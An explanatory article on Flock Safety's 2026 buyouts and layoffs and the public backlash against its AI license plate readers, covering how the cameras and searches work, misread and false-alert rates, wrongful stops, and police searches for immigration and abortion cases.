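# Flock Safety's 2026 job cuts and the backlash against its AI license plate cameras

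## The job cuts and the company that made them

Flock Safety is an Atlanta company that makes automated license plate readers, roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles and turn their plates into searchable records. It operates more than 120,000 of them, according to Wenk (2026), in *Flock Safety to lay off 28% of workforce*. About 270 people left in a first round of cuts in October 2026, and on December 2 the founders announced that they would lay off another 28% of the workforce, or 391 people according to a state filing. By then, reporters had shown that local police ran searches for federal immigration agents and that some officers used their access to spy on spouses and former girlfriends. Many cities voted to take the cameras down or switch to another supplier, according to Cox (2026), in *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff*.

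Three Georgia Tech graduates founded Flock in 2017: Garrett Langley, now chief executive; Paige Todd, who heads personnel; and Matt Feury, the chief technology officer. It began as a side project, and according to Wikipedia they built the first cameras by hand around Langley's dining room table. After a detective in DeKalb County, Georgia, told Langley that the product had helped solve a home break-in, he told the other two to quit their jobs. By 2024 Flock had cameras in more than 4,000 cities across 42 states, and in April of that year it employed just over 900 people.

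Flock's early customers were largely private. It has sold license plate readers to homeowners' associations (the bodies that manage shared property in American housing developments) and neighborhood watch groups since 2017, according to Wilkins's *Flock Safety Hits Staff With Massive Layoffs* (2026). The public argument now centers on its police customers. Thousands of law enforcement agencies have contracts with the company, according to AP's *Amid public backlash, surveillance tech company Flock announces platform changes*. Flock still markets to private customers, and the website that carries *An Important Update on Our Team*, its notice of the December layoffs, has sales pages for shops, banks, hospitals, apartment buildings, schools and places of worship. The site also offers video cameras, gunshot detectors, mobile security trailers and drones.

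Investors valued Flock at $8.4 billion in an April 2026 funding round, according to *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026). Wilkins puts the valuation at $8.3 billion, after a $500 million round in August. April seems the more likely date, because *Flock tightens guardrails* (Capelouto, 2026) already called Flock an $8.4 billion startup on August 13. Either way, Flock was offering employees money to leave within about five months of the deal.

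### What a license plate reader does

An automated license plate reader, or ALPR, photographs passing cars and uses software to read each plate and store the result with the time and place. Flock's cameras stand on streets and highways and use AI to capture the make of the car and other features as well as the plate, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). Cox also lists color and model. The cameras can therefore record useful information about a car even when its plate is missing or muddy.

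A read is a stored record of one vehicle passing one camera. A commuter who passes four cameras on the way to work and the same four on the way home generates eight reads a day, or forty in a five-day week, even if the police have no reason to suspect the driver of anything.

Police use reads in two ways. First, the software checks each new read against a hot list of wanted plates, such as those of stolen cars, and alerts officers at once if there is a match. Second, officers can run a historical search of stored reads to see where a vehicle has been. If a witness to a burglary remembers most of a plate, for example, an officer can look for matching cars that passed nearby that night, and then for the places where cameras recorded the most likely one afterwards.

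Checking a plate against a hot list takes only a moment, and if the plate is not wanted, the system does not need to keep the read. A historical search works only if the system has kept everybody's reads, because nobody knows in advance which car will matter. Most of the privacy argument is about historical searches, which Cox notes police typically run without a warrant.

Searches can go back only as far as the retention period, the number of days the system keeps a read before deleting it. Flock's default was 30 days, and Langley said in 2026 that the company would cut it to seven, according to TechSpot.

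A national lookup searches the cameras of all agencies in the country that have agreed to share. An officer in one state can use it to find a car in another without calling anyone. Cox describes the pooled database behind it as one of Flock's main attractions for police and also its most controversial feature. The main written check on searches is the audit log, which records who searched, when, for which plate and for what stated reason.

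### September: an offer to leave

The first public sign of staffing trouble at Flock was a buyout offer, which the company called a voluntary separation program. A buyout gives severance pay to employees who choose to leave, whereas in a layoff the employer decides who goes. WIRED broke the story, and Landymore (2026) summarized the terms it reported in *Signs of Crisis at Flock as It Offers Employees Buyouts to Quit*. Applications opened on Friday, September 18. Flock was to tell applicants its decision on October 9, and most of those accepted would leave by October 29.

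Those who left would get several months of health coverage and up to two years to exercise their stock options. Some employees reportedly said their offers ran to tens of thousands of dollars. An option is a right to buy shares at a price set earlier, and people who leave a startup often have only about three months to use it. In that time, they have to find the cash to buy private-company shares that they may not be able to sell for years. Two years gives them more time to judge whether the shares are worth buying, which was a reasonable question about Flock in September 2026.

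The company told staff that this was the most generous package it had ever offered and that it gave them "greater agency." Landymore was more critical, describing Flock's choice as buyouts or layoffs. People familiar with the program told WIRED that they expected a significant number of employees to leave, and that cancelled and unrenewed contracts could leave the company short of its revenue goals. There were also rumors that Flock might sell part or all of the business.

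The buyouts were voluntary in that employees chose whether to apply, but Flock decided which applications to accept. This gave management some control over who left, which is the usual worry with buyouts because employees with the best prospects elsewhere have the most reason to take the money.

### October: buyouts that read like layoffs

On October 9, the day applicants were due to hear, Reuters reported that Flock was cutting several hundred jobs amid the backlash. Other outlets took this to mean dismissals. A typical headline, published that evening on the technology site Engadget, was *Flock Safety Is Reportedly Planning Major Layoffs Now That Everyone Hates It* (Miller, 2026). Two months later, Wilkins still described October as a round of layoffs in which Flock cut 270 people from a staff of around 1,600.

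The October cuts were probably voluntary departures rather than layoffs. Primack, who broke the news of the December cuts for Axios, wrote that the October round reduced headcount by 18% and was "structured as voluntary separation agreements." In December the founders listed the savings they had already tried. Newsday's *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) lists these as lower spending on software, travel and events, plus a voluntary separation program. The Financial Times, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Flock To Cut 28% of Workforce Amid AI 'Surveillance State' Backlash* (2026), lists the same items and calls the program "voluntary redundancy." Neither list includes an earlier layoff.

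The timing also suggests that the departures were buyouts. Flock had told staff three weeks earlier that buyout decisions would come on October 9, the date of the reported mass departures. A separate round of dismissals that day is possible, but the later coverage can be explained without one. The October figure of about 270 is therefore best read as the number of people leaving under the program that opened in September.

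It is unclear how freely the volunteers chose to leave. An employee who suspects that layoffs are next may volunteer just to get the better terms. Anyone who reasoned that way in September was right, since the December layoff came less than five weeks after most of the volunteers were due to leave.

### December: the layoff

On Wednesday, December 2, Langley and Todd emailed the remaining employees and posted a version of the message on the company's website. This time Flock decided who would leave instead of offering a program to apply for, and the cuts took effect the same day, according to WSB-TV's *Flock announces layoffs, nearly 400 positions gone* (2026), which reported the company's notice to Georgia labor officials. American employers above a certain size must file this notice, called a WARN notice after the law that requires it, when they carry out a mass layoff.

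Primack obtained the severance terms. Each person would receive at least nine weeks of pay, plus two weeks for each year at the company. Someone who had been at Flock since its first year, 2017, would get about half a year's pay. Flock added a stipend toward COBRA, the federal scheme that lets former employees stay on the company health plan at their own expense, and again extended the time to exercise stock options to two years. According to the Financial Times, the package also included help finding new work.

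The nine-week minimum may have been pay in place of notice. The WARN law generally requires 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and these employees apparently lost their jobs on the day they were told. Nine weeks is 63 days, just over that requirement, although Primack does not draw the connection.

The people dismissed in December got health coverage and stock option terms broadly like those of the September volunteers. It is impossible to tell from the reported figures whether they got less cash, because the September amounts are anecdotal and the December ones depend on length of service.

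The founders announced the cut in a message that defined the company's mission as solving crime. They called the past year "the most challenging we've faced" and wrote that some difficulties were common to the industry and others were specific to Flock, without saying which. They wrote that they heard thanks from crime victims every day and a heroic story from a customer every Friday, and that staying true to the mission meant keeping the business healthy.

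The founders said they were cutting jobs because they needed to manage costs and growth had been slower in 2026. Cox reads their message as a tacit admission of the controversy over the cameras, which seems right, but Newsday points out that the company did not name officers' misuse of the system as a reason for the cuts. The founders promised to say more at a coming all-hands meeting, including how they planned to speed up growth in 2027.

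The published parts of the message do not show which jobs were cut. The coverage has no breakdown by team or occupation, so it is unclear whether the cuts fell on sales staff, engineers, camera installers or someone else. A breakdown could help explain the cuts, because a company that had lost customers would cut different jobs from one that had changed its plans for its products.

The founders wrote that Flock would concentrate its remaining staff on drones, which they called its fastest-growing product line. The company would also release a plate reader product with stronger guardrails against abuse, as well as other products for community safety.

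Reports disagree about Flock's plan for its drone business. Primack wrote that Flock was folding its drone team into its broader technology products team. Newsday reported nearly the opposite, that the drone business, Aerodome, would run as an independent brand with its own engineers. Cox wrote only that the drone product would come under one leader, which is compatible with either account. Primack's and Newsday's accounts cannot both be accurate, and the difference matters for guessing whether Flock is building up the drone business as its future or just saving on managers.

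### How many people left

The percentages are consistent across news outlets, but the headcounts differ. Landymore, following WIRED, reported that Flock had 1,500 employees in September. Primack reported around 1,600 before the October cuts. WSB-TV and Newsday, citing the state notice, both reported 1,409 at the time of the December layoff. The table shows what each figure implies.

| Starting point | Left in October | Staff before December cut | December cut | Staff afterwards |
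|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (Landymore) | 270 (18%) | 1,230 | 344 (28%) | 886 |
| 1,600 (Primack) | 288 (18%) | 1,312 | 367 (28%) | 945 |
| State notice | not given | 1,409 | 391 (27.8%) | 1,018 |

The familiar October figures of 18% and 270 people fit a starting headcount of 1,500 but not 1,600, since 270 is exactly 18% of 1,500 and just under 17% of 1,600. But Primack's first report said the December layoff would affect more than 350 people, which fits only the larger headcount. A company that started at 1,500 would have lost about 344 people in December, while one that started at 1,600 would have lost about 367.

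Both estimates are below the 391 in the notice. The notice is still the best evidence for December because it is a formal filing that gives both the number of jobs cut and the size of the workforce before the cuts, and the two figures match the announced 28%. But it is hard to reconcile with the October cuts. If 270 people left then and 1,409 remained, Flock must have started with about 1,680 employees, more than anyone reported.

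The difference probably has ordinary explanations. "Around 1,600" is a round number. Under the September schedule, most but not all of the volunteers were to leave by October 29, so a few dozen may still have been on the payroll on December 2. Flock may also have kept hiring in some areas. If the company started at 1,600 and lost 270, these explanations need to account for about 80 people. If it started at 1,500, they need to account for about 180, which is a lot for eight weeks at a company that was trying to save money. The larger starting figure therefore fits better, and the October cut was probably nearer 17% of the staff than 18%.

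Flock filed the notice of its December cuts in Georgia, but Newsday reported that the notice does not establish how many of the 391 workers were based there. Many may well have worked elsewhere, since Flock has cameras all over the country. Wilkins's statement that the cuts fell on nearly 400 workers at the Georgia headquarters therefore also needs correcting.

According to the published percentages, the two rounds together cut Flock's workforce by about 41%. The first round left 82% of the staff, and the second left 72% of those, or 59% of the original total. Adding 18% and 28% to get 46% would overstate the loss because the second cut came out of a smaller workforce. The headcounts show a smaller fall of about 36%, from 1,600 employees to the 1,018 implied by the notice. The difference comes from the roughly 80 people unaccounted for in the October figures.

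Either result is severe for a company that had raised money at a valuation of more than $8 billion that spring. Flock had a little over 900 employees in April 2024 and about 1,000 after the December layoff, so the cuts undid most of the hiring of the two and a half years in between.

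## How a camera turns a passing car into a searchable record

A standard Flock plate reader is a small camera on a pole. It needs no wiring because it runs on a solar panel and sends its pictures over LTE, an ordinary cellular network. According to *Developers* (2020), a post by Qualcomm, whose processor the camera used, most plate readers of the time depended on expensive infrastructure. Flock built its prototypes around off-the-shelf phones instead. The resulting camera ran Android, could hibernate to save power, and handled up to 15,000 vehicles a day at speeds of up to 75 miles an hour.

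### One car passes one camera

When a car drives past, a motion sensor triggers the camera, which takes its first picture in less than a tenth of a second and uses infrared to get a clear image at night, according to Flock Safety (2025). This step needs no machine learning. CEHRP (2022) took apart an older model and concluded that people and bicycles probably trigger the sensor too.

The camera takes roughly six to 12 still images of the pickup, according to a ZDNET article that beSpacific quotes. Taking several pictures makes it more likely that at least one shows the plate sharply and without glare. For wide, fast roads, Flock Safety's *License Plate Readers* advertises a long-range model that covers several lanes and vehicles going over 100 miles an hour.

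Machine learning begins after the camera uploads the images. Software in the cloud identifies the characters on the plate and analyzes features such as the car's color and make, according to a Flock Safety sheet in a city's meeting papers. Plate-reading software usually works in two stages. One model locates the plate in the image, and another converts it into letters and digits and assigns a confidence score. The software must also identify the issuing state, since two states can use the same number. Flock withholds low-confidence reads from users, according to Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025).

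The software also classifies the vehicle by make, model, color and body type. ZDNET reports that it can capture direction of travel, damage, aftermarket wheels and bumper stickers as well. Flock has sold this feature under the names Vehicle Fingerprint and Vehicle Signature.

Flock's public documents give only a rough idea of the models it uses. The most detailed is a patent by Langley and Feury, Flock Group's *System and method for object based query of video content* (2020). It describes software that assigns each object in a video frame to a class, notes its features, and stores both with confidence scores, the time and the place. The software also calculates "fingerprint data" for each object and compares it with other frames and other cameras' footage to make the identification more reliable. If one frame of the pickup is ambiguous, the others can help identify it. The patent's classification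 codes cover neural networks, but a patent from 2020 is weak evidence of what Flock runs today.

Flock's models learn from footage labeled by people. Flock accidentally exposed some of its training materials, and 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* used them to show that workers in the Philippines, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, review and classify footage of vehicles and people. According to Futurism, their tasks included sorting vehicles by color, make and model and typing out license plates.

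Flock's policy limits training to less than 1% of plate reader images, with identifying information removed. Flock Safety's *Not All License Plate Readers are Equal* (2026) reports more than 20 billion reads a month across the network, so 1% would still be at least 200 million a month.

Under the policy, the finished read of the pickup consists of images of the plate and the vehicle, the vehicle's characteristics, the plate number, the state, the date, the time and the camera's location. It does not include the driver's name, but police can look up the registered owner from the plate. The camera holds the data briefly, then transfers it to Amazon's cloud service for government customers. Flock's customers can set their own retention period instead of using the company's default. The Roseville Police Department in California, for example, keeps its reads for 60 days.

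The hot-list check requires no machine learning. Some lists are national, such as the FBI's list of stolen vehicles and AMBER alerts for abducted children, while customers make others themselves. The sample alerts on Flock's sheet include one for a suspended student entering a campus.

A plate can trigger an alert without being an exact match. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Flock's explanation that police like to get an alert if any of the characters they entered appear on a plate. This helps when a witness remembers only half a plate, but it also flags more cars that nobody is looking for.

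### Finding a car without its plate

Criminals swap, cover and steal plates, and temporary paper ones fade, so Flock lets police search by a vehicle's appearance. An officer who knows only that a burglar drove a blue pickup with a ladder rack can search for records with those features and set an alert for the next time such a truck passes a camera.

FreeForm, which Flock launched in February 2025, lets officers search for a car by describing it in plain English, such as "blue SUV with a racing stripe" (Flock Safety, 2025). Before, officers chose from fixed filters such as make and color, and could not search for a detail like a racing stripe. An operator with the police in Elk Grove, California, quoted on Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm*, describes going through as many as 6,000 results to find one car, compared with three using FreeForm.

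Flock does not name the technique behind FreeForm on its product page, but similar search tools commonly use a neural network trained on captioned pictures. The network converts both images and phrases into lists of numbers. A picture of a striped blue SUV and the words for it get similar numbers, so the software can rank stored images by how closely their numbers match those for the officer's phrase. If FreeForm works this way, nobody has to label racing stripes in advance, but the results are only the best available matches and may not include the car in question.

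WIRED reporters reconstructed part of the software from code it sends to officers' browsers. According to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, they found that officers can refine the results by rating their relevance, and that the screen displays a warning that AI makes mistakes. Officers have no real way to judge how often it does, and Flock's published accuracy figures don't help because they are for plates.

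Flock is also testing OS Investigate, a tool that connects vehicle reads with police case files and arrest records, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, which also draws on WIRED's reporting. An officer can enter a plate and ask which other vehicles were near it, or ask for likely witnesses.

### What the system can find about people

Flock says its plate readers capture information about vehicles, not people. FreeForm can search for people, but those results come from video cameras, either Flock's own or other companies' cameras connected to its software. The product page gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as an example search.

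404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of police searches for people, including a "person on skateboard" and a heavy-set man in a black and white hat. Some searches included tattoos, signs of political affiliation or race. TechRadar reports that the software blocks certain search terms related to race, ethnicity and religion, so either Flock added those blocks after these searches or the blocks miss some searches. WIRED also found a watch list that monitors video from part of a city until it shows someone who fits a description, such as a person wearing scrubs.

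Plate readers are becoming more like video cameras. On its plate reader page, Flock advertises alerts that detect people in restricted areas at set times without recognizing personal characteristics. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, says Flock has announced that police will be able to get live video and 15-second clips from the plate readers. Plate reader searches are organized around vehicles, but the cameras may also record information about people.

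Flock Safety's *Not all LPRs are created equal* lists face recognition as "Not included. Not planned." Reporting on FreeForm is consistent with this, describing searches by clothing, tattoos and build. A clothing search gives police footage of an unnamed person, and it stops working when the person changes clothes. The lack of face recognition protects pedestrians more than drivers, because a plate already leads to a name.

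Flock's other devices record what a roadside photograph cannot. According to Flock Safety's *Video Cameras*, the company's video cameras provide live and recorded footage, so police can see what happened before and after a car passed. Audio detectors pick up gunfire and other noises the company considers critical, according to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*, and drones provide live video from places without a fixed camera.

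### How often the software misreads a plate

Flock says its cameras capture over 98% of plates, read over 96% of characters correctly and identify the correct state over 97% of the time. *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a case study by the public relations firm Red Banyan, collects these figures and criticizes Flock for publishing them without a method or sample size. In a lawsuit, however, Flock said its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates.

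A small error rate per character becomes a larger one per plate. If the software reads each character correctly 96% of the time and errors are independent, it gets all seven characters of a plate right only 0.96⁷, or about 75%, of the time. Red Banyan makes this calculation and presents the result as hard to reconcile with Flock's 93% figure. But "over 96%" could mean 99%, and 0.99⁷ is about 93%, so Flock's figures may be consistent. The 93% figure is more useful because police search for whole plates.

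Independent tests would settle the question. IPVM, which tests surveillance equipment, asked Flock to let it run a test with a police agency or community, but Flock did not respond. In a 2025 FAQ, Flock cites a comparison by a "neutral law enforcement agency" in which its cameras made 30% more accurate reads than a competitor's, without naming the agency or the competitor.

The best public evidence of the cameras' accuracy in actual use comes from Roseville. Police there examined 1,427 alerts for stolen vehicles or felonies from 2023 and 2024 and found that 1,011 of them, or 71%, were misreads and the other 416 were correct matches. In April 2025, a supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong. The cameras also missed some vehicles that police wanted, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*.

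Flock told Business Insider that Roseville was unusual because its cameras were older, were mounted higher and farther from traffic than the company recommends, and had been set up at the city's request to photograph only the backs of vehicles. Jalopnik accepts some of this but asks why Flock, which installs and maintains its own equipment, did not replace the cameras. The question is fair, since the city had been complaining for years.

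Roseville's records also show that the software confused 8 with 9, 2 with 3 and 1 with 4, and that it misread one resident's plate at least six times. Accuracy depends on conditions too, and in a guide for buyers, Flock Safety recommends testing plate readers at night, in bad weather, in glare, at different speeds and on different types of plate.

### Why false alerts can outnumber true ones

Roseville's 71% figure is a share of alerts, which are a tiny and unrepresentative part of all reads, so it does not mean that the cameras misread 71% of plates. Even an accurate camera can produce mostly false alerts if it is looking for something rare.

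The numbers in this example are assumed. Suppose cameras make a million reads, 100 of them of wanted cars, the software misreads 1% of plates, and one misread in 1,000 happens to match a plate on the hot list.

The software correctly reads the plates of 99 of the 100 wanted cars, which produces 99 true alerts. It misreads about 10,000 of the other 999,900 plates, and one in 1,000 of those misreads sets off an alert, which adds 10 false ones. Police therefore receive 109 alerts, about 9% of them false.

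Now suppose only 10 of the million reads are of wanted cars. True alerts fall to about 10. There are still 10 false alerts, because those come from cars that aren't wanted, so half of all alerts are now false. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a misread rate of 7%, which assumes the worst case, that all seven plates Flock misses out of 100 are misreads.

| Wanted cars per million reads | True alerts | False alerts | Share false | Share false if 7% of plates are misread |
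|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 10 | 9% | 43% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 91% | 99% |

At the 1% misread rate, about four wanted cars per million reads would produce Roseville's 71%. But Flock concedes that the cameras there were old and badly placed, so the misread rate was probably higher and wanted cars more common. Roseville's page gives the number of alerts but not the number of reads, so it is impossible to separate the effect of misreads from the effect of wanted cars being rare.

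The chance that a misread matches a wanted plate, assumed here to be one in 1,000, rises with a longer hot list or an alert setting that accepts partial matches. Misreads also aren't random. If the software keeps reading the 8 on a resident's plate as a 9, and the resulting number belongs to a stolen car, the resident will set off an alert at every camera that makes the same mistake.

This is why an officer should first compare the plate in the photograph with the plate on the list. The check takes a few seconds and removes most of the false alerts in the table. With 10 wanted cars per million reads, an officer who skipped the check and stopped every flagged car would stop an innocent driver half the time.

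### Stops of innocent drivers

On February 11, 2026, police in Sherwood, Arkansas, stopped a couple at gunpoint and handcuffed both in front of their children. According to Carscoops, a camera had misread their license plate, and the officer did not notice the difference until it was too late. Checking the plate first would have prevented the stop.

In Amber Newell's case, the hot list was wrong, not the camera. Police in Wisconsin twice stopped her with guns drawn in one week in August 2026 because cameras had flagged her car in connection with a Milwaukee homicide. Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake* reports that, according to Milwaukee police, the alert should have been deleted days earlier, but a staff member never cleared it. Comparing the photograph with the list would not have helped Newell, because the plates matched.

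Joel Feder, an editor at the car website The Drive, was test-driving a Range Rover in Minnesota when police surrounded the car. The hot list contained 34 DTM, and Feder's plate was 34 10 DTM, with the 10 in smaller type. FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops* blames the camera, but Schneier quotes Flock as saying that the system would have flagged the car even if the 10 had been full size, because of how police want partial matches to work. Flock added that it trains officers to verify the whole plate. The software worked as Flock had set it up, so the blame belongs with the matching rule and with the officers who did not check.

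Outdated or mistaken lists may well cause more wrongful stops than misreads. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, has cataloged at least 27 cases of innocent drivers whom police stopped at gunpoint or jailed after plate reader errors. Red Banyan reports that machine error explains only about a third of them. The catalog includes a Colorado driver whom police repeatedly pulled over after officers put the wrong plate number on a hot list. These cases reached the news or the courts, so they don't show how often such stops happen.

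The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) comes closer to a systematic count. It looked at alerts from August and September 2025. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but the car was not stolen. Alerts led to the recovery of 337 stolen cars in the same period.

The audit says only that officers investigated 161 alerts and found the cars were not stolen, but 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* treats all 161 as traffic stops. Red Banyan reports that about one in three alerts were false, but it divides 161 by the sum of 161 and 337, which leaves out thousands of alerts on which officers recorded no action. The alerts came from cameras that another company, Axon, had installed inside police cars, so the figures don't measure the performance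 of Flock's roadside cameras. They do show that a correctly read plate can still trigger a false alert if the list is out of date.

Mistakes of either kind are dangerous because police may use high-risk tactics on an innocent driver whose car they believe is stolen. The audit found 68 stops that followed alerts and ended in arrests, and officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of them. This typically means calling for backup and a helicopter and ordering people out of the car with guns drawn.

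Police can catch these errors before stopping anyone. None of Roseville's 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher there compares the photograph with the hot list and calls the agency that listed the plate to ask whether it still wants the car. An officer then has to see the physical plate and read it back. The comparison would have cleared the family in Sherwood, and the phone call might have cleared Newell. Kentucky, Montana, New Hampshire, Oregon, Virginia and Washington require police to verify an alert before making a stop, according to Jalopnik. California does not, so Roseville's checks depend on its police department's policy.

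## How police search and share records across the country

A police department's own cameras can't track a car outside the city, so Flock lets departments search one another's license plate records. Reporting on departments searching cameras they didn't own first turned cities against the company.

### From login to audit log

An officer starts a historical search by logging in to Flock's software, which has required a second proof of identity besides the password since early August 2026. The officer enters a plate or a description of the car, chooses how far back to look, and picks the cameras to search. These can be the department's own or those other agencies share with it.

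Officers must also give a reason for every search, according to Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a statement signed by Langley. The software offers a menu of reasons and a free text field for a case number, which agencies could choose whether to require. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Langley (2026) said Flock would require a case code for every police search by the end of 2026. Officers will be able to skip the code in an emergency, but an administrator will then review the search.

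The search returns the matching reads, which the officer can use to map the car's movements (Koebler, 2025, *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*). The agencies that own the other cameras don't have to approve the search first.

Finally, the software permanently saves the search and its reason in the log of every agency whose cameras the search covered. Flock calls this log a network audit. A national search by one officer in Houston leaves an entry in thousands of logs, including those of small towns in other states. The Barbed Wire (2025), a Texas news site, pointed out that the entry does not show what the search found or what anyone did with the result.

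### Who can search a city's cameras

Each Flock customer has an administrator who controls sharing. A police department can keep its plate records to itself, share them with agencies it picks, or share them with every agency within a chosen distance or in its state. The widest setting is the national lookup, which Flock says it built for missing-person cases and far-reaching crimes such as trafficking. The company says the lookup accepts only complete plate numbers, so an officer cannot use it to search for every blue pickup in the country.

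To use the national lookup, an agency must share its own cameras. According to Flock's user guide, which Koebler quotes, an agency that turns the lookup on lets "all law enforcement agencies across the country" that have also turned it on search its cameras. National searches by Dallas police in March 2025 covered 6,674 camera networks with 77,771 devices, an average of fewer than 12 per network. By joining, a town with a dozen cameras could gain access to almost 78,000, and officers at thousands of other agencies could search the town's cameras.

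Most police chiefs would take that trade, but it also led to local cameras being used for purposes their cities had never approved. A city council might buy cameras to find stolen cars, and its police might join the national lookup to follow thieves across state lines. Officers in other states, working under different laws, could then decide what to search those cameras for. The network audit recorded each search, but the city learned of it only if somebody read the log.

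### Searches for immigration agents

Researchers who asked to remain anonymous obtained the Danville, Illinois, police department's network audit through a public records request and shared it with 404 Media. The log covered June 1, 2024, to May 5, 2025, and contained millions of searches by police around the country. According to Koebler, the researchers found more than 4,000 searches in which the stated reason included a word connected with immigration.

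Officers typed reasons for their searches such as "immigration," "ICE WARRANT" and "ICE+ERO." ICE is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and ERO is its deportation branch. ICE had no contract with Flock. Local and state police ran the searches for it, sometimes as part of an investigation and others as an informal favor.

Some of the 4,000 searches may not have been for deportation cases. Many entries named only Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a division of ICE that also investigates other crimes. Police in Evanston, Illinois, said they had been helping HSI find a member of a nationwide retail theft ring. The Missouri State Highway Patrol said a search it had labeled "immigration" followed a traffic stop with signs of human trafficking. But the count also leaves out searches that did not cover Danville's cameras and those for which officers gave a vaguer reason.

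The Barbed Wire examined the same log for Texas and separated HSI searches from the rest. From June to December 2024, Texas agencies ran 91 of the searches and named HSI in nearly 70% of them. In the first four months or so of 2025, they ran 216, about four times as many per month, and gave immigration enforcement or something close to it as the reason for 180. Houston police ran 109 of the 180, and the state's Department of Public Safety ran 50. Dallas police ran 17, all marked "ICE+ERO," but told The Barbed Wire that the department does not enforce immigration laws. Ordinary criminal investigations could therefore explain most of the 2024 searches, but not most of the 2025 searches.

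Illinois bans using plate reader data for immigration enforcement. Danville's police chief told 404 Media that the log did not show his department running searches for ICE, and the mayor said "what is being alleged is not happening." The chief may well have been right about his own officers, but other departments had run the searches in question on Danville's cameras.

Since January 2024, Flock had tried to prevent this by requiring agencies outside Illinois to attest in its software that they would follow Illinois law before accessing the state's data. Officers still entered "immigration" as a reason for searches. In June 2025, after finding such searches, Flock began to exclude Illinois cameras from any search whose stated reason contained a prohibited term.

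Police also searched school cameras. From December 2025 to early January 2026, more than 3,000 agencies searched the cameras of the Alvin school district near Houston over 733,000 times, according to The Independent's summary of an investigation by The Guardian and The 74. Thirty of those agencies gave immigration-related reasons for 620 searches. That is fewer than one search in 1,000, and the Danville share was also well below 1%. But at least some of those reasons were accurate, since several police leaders acknowledged searching school cameras to help enforce federal immigration law, according to Reader Supported News' *Local Police Aid ICE by Tapping School Cameras Amid Trump's Immigration Crackdown*.

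### The search for a woman who had an abortion

On May 9, 2025, a sergeant in Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman's car and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female." His first search covered a week of reads from 17,684 cameras, and his second covered a month of reads from 83,345. The second search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal, 404 Media reported later that month in *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman*.

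The sheriff, Adam King, said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock gave a similar account in June, saying that relatives had called for help after she ran away, that deputies were looking for a missing person, not a suspect, and that she never faced charges. It also said it had audited all searches on its plate readers and found no credible case of police using the readers to locate women seeking health care.

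The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that wants cities to end their plate reader programs, later obtained police and court records that contradict much of this. The lead detective swore in an affidavit that deputies were conducting a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus," and did not mention worried relatives or blood. According to EFF, the woman's partner had called the deputies more than two weeks after the abortion. Deputies collected his photographs and the envelope the medication had arrived in. They asked prosecutors about charging her, and the prosecutors replied that state law did not allow it.

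The sergeant's report supports the sheriff's account. He wrote that officers at the house had told him about a large amount of blood, and that he feared the partner had hurt the woman and her children. His fear was reasonable, since she later told deputies that the partner had choked her and held a gun to her head, and prosecutors charged him over the assault. But the sergeant wrote his report on June 5, after the story had become a national controversy, and did not explain why he had given an abortion as the reason for the search.

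Deputies may have been worried about the woman and investigating her at the same time. Flock is right that nobody charged her, but its claim that she was never under criminal investigation seems to conflict with the affidavit. Flock has not withdrawn the claim. In August 2026, 404 Media reported that Langley had told police the outlet's story was "entirely false."

Langley also told Forbes that the case showed everything working as it should. This is fair as a description of the software. The sergeant had an account, a plate, a case number and a stated reason, and Flock required nothing more. The search's legality in Washington or Illinois did not affect whether it went through.

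### The Illinois audit and the federal pilots

*Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (Adams, 2025) reports that the Texas search prompted the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, to audit Flock. His office examined a sample of 12 local police agencies. In August 2025, Giannoulias announced that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the parent agency of the Border Patrol, access to Illinois data through a pilot program.

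Giannoulias said this broke the state law against sharing plate data for immigration enforcement. Flock disagreed, and the question is open because the sharing's legality depends on its purpose. Illinois Times published the counterargument that CBP may have used the data to investigate human trafficking. The law sets no specific penalty.

On August 25, Langley (2025) acknowledged in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that Flock had pilots with CBP and HSI, which he said were meant to combat human trafficking and fentanyl distribution. He wrote that some of Flock's public statements had been inaccurate and that the company had not created separate permissions for federal users. Flock paused the pilots and promised to label federal agencies clearly and to stop adding them to the statewide and national lookups, although a local department can still choose to share directly with a federal agency.

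Customs and Border Protection regularly searched more than 80,000 Flock cameras, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*, which drew on data from three police departments. One department said it had not known it was sharing data with the agency. According to a letter from Senator Ron Wyden that 404 Media obtained, Homeland Security Investigations ran nearly 200 searches, and the Secret Service also had access. Flock Safety later published dates of access for several federal agencies, including these.

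| Federal agency | Access began | Access ended |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), Louisville | August 23, 2022 | May 19, 2025 |
| ATF, Nashville | February 2023 | June 23, 2025 |
| Naval Criminal Investigative Service pilot | January 2, 2025 | April 5, 2025 |
| HSI pilot | March 3, 2025 | May 1, 2025 |
| CBP pilot | May 9, 2025 | August 24, 2025 |

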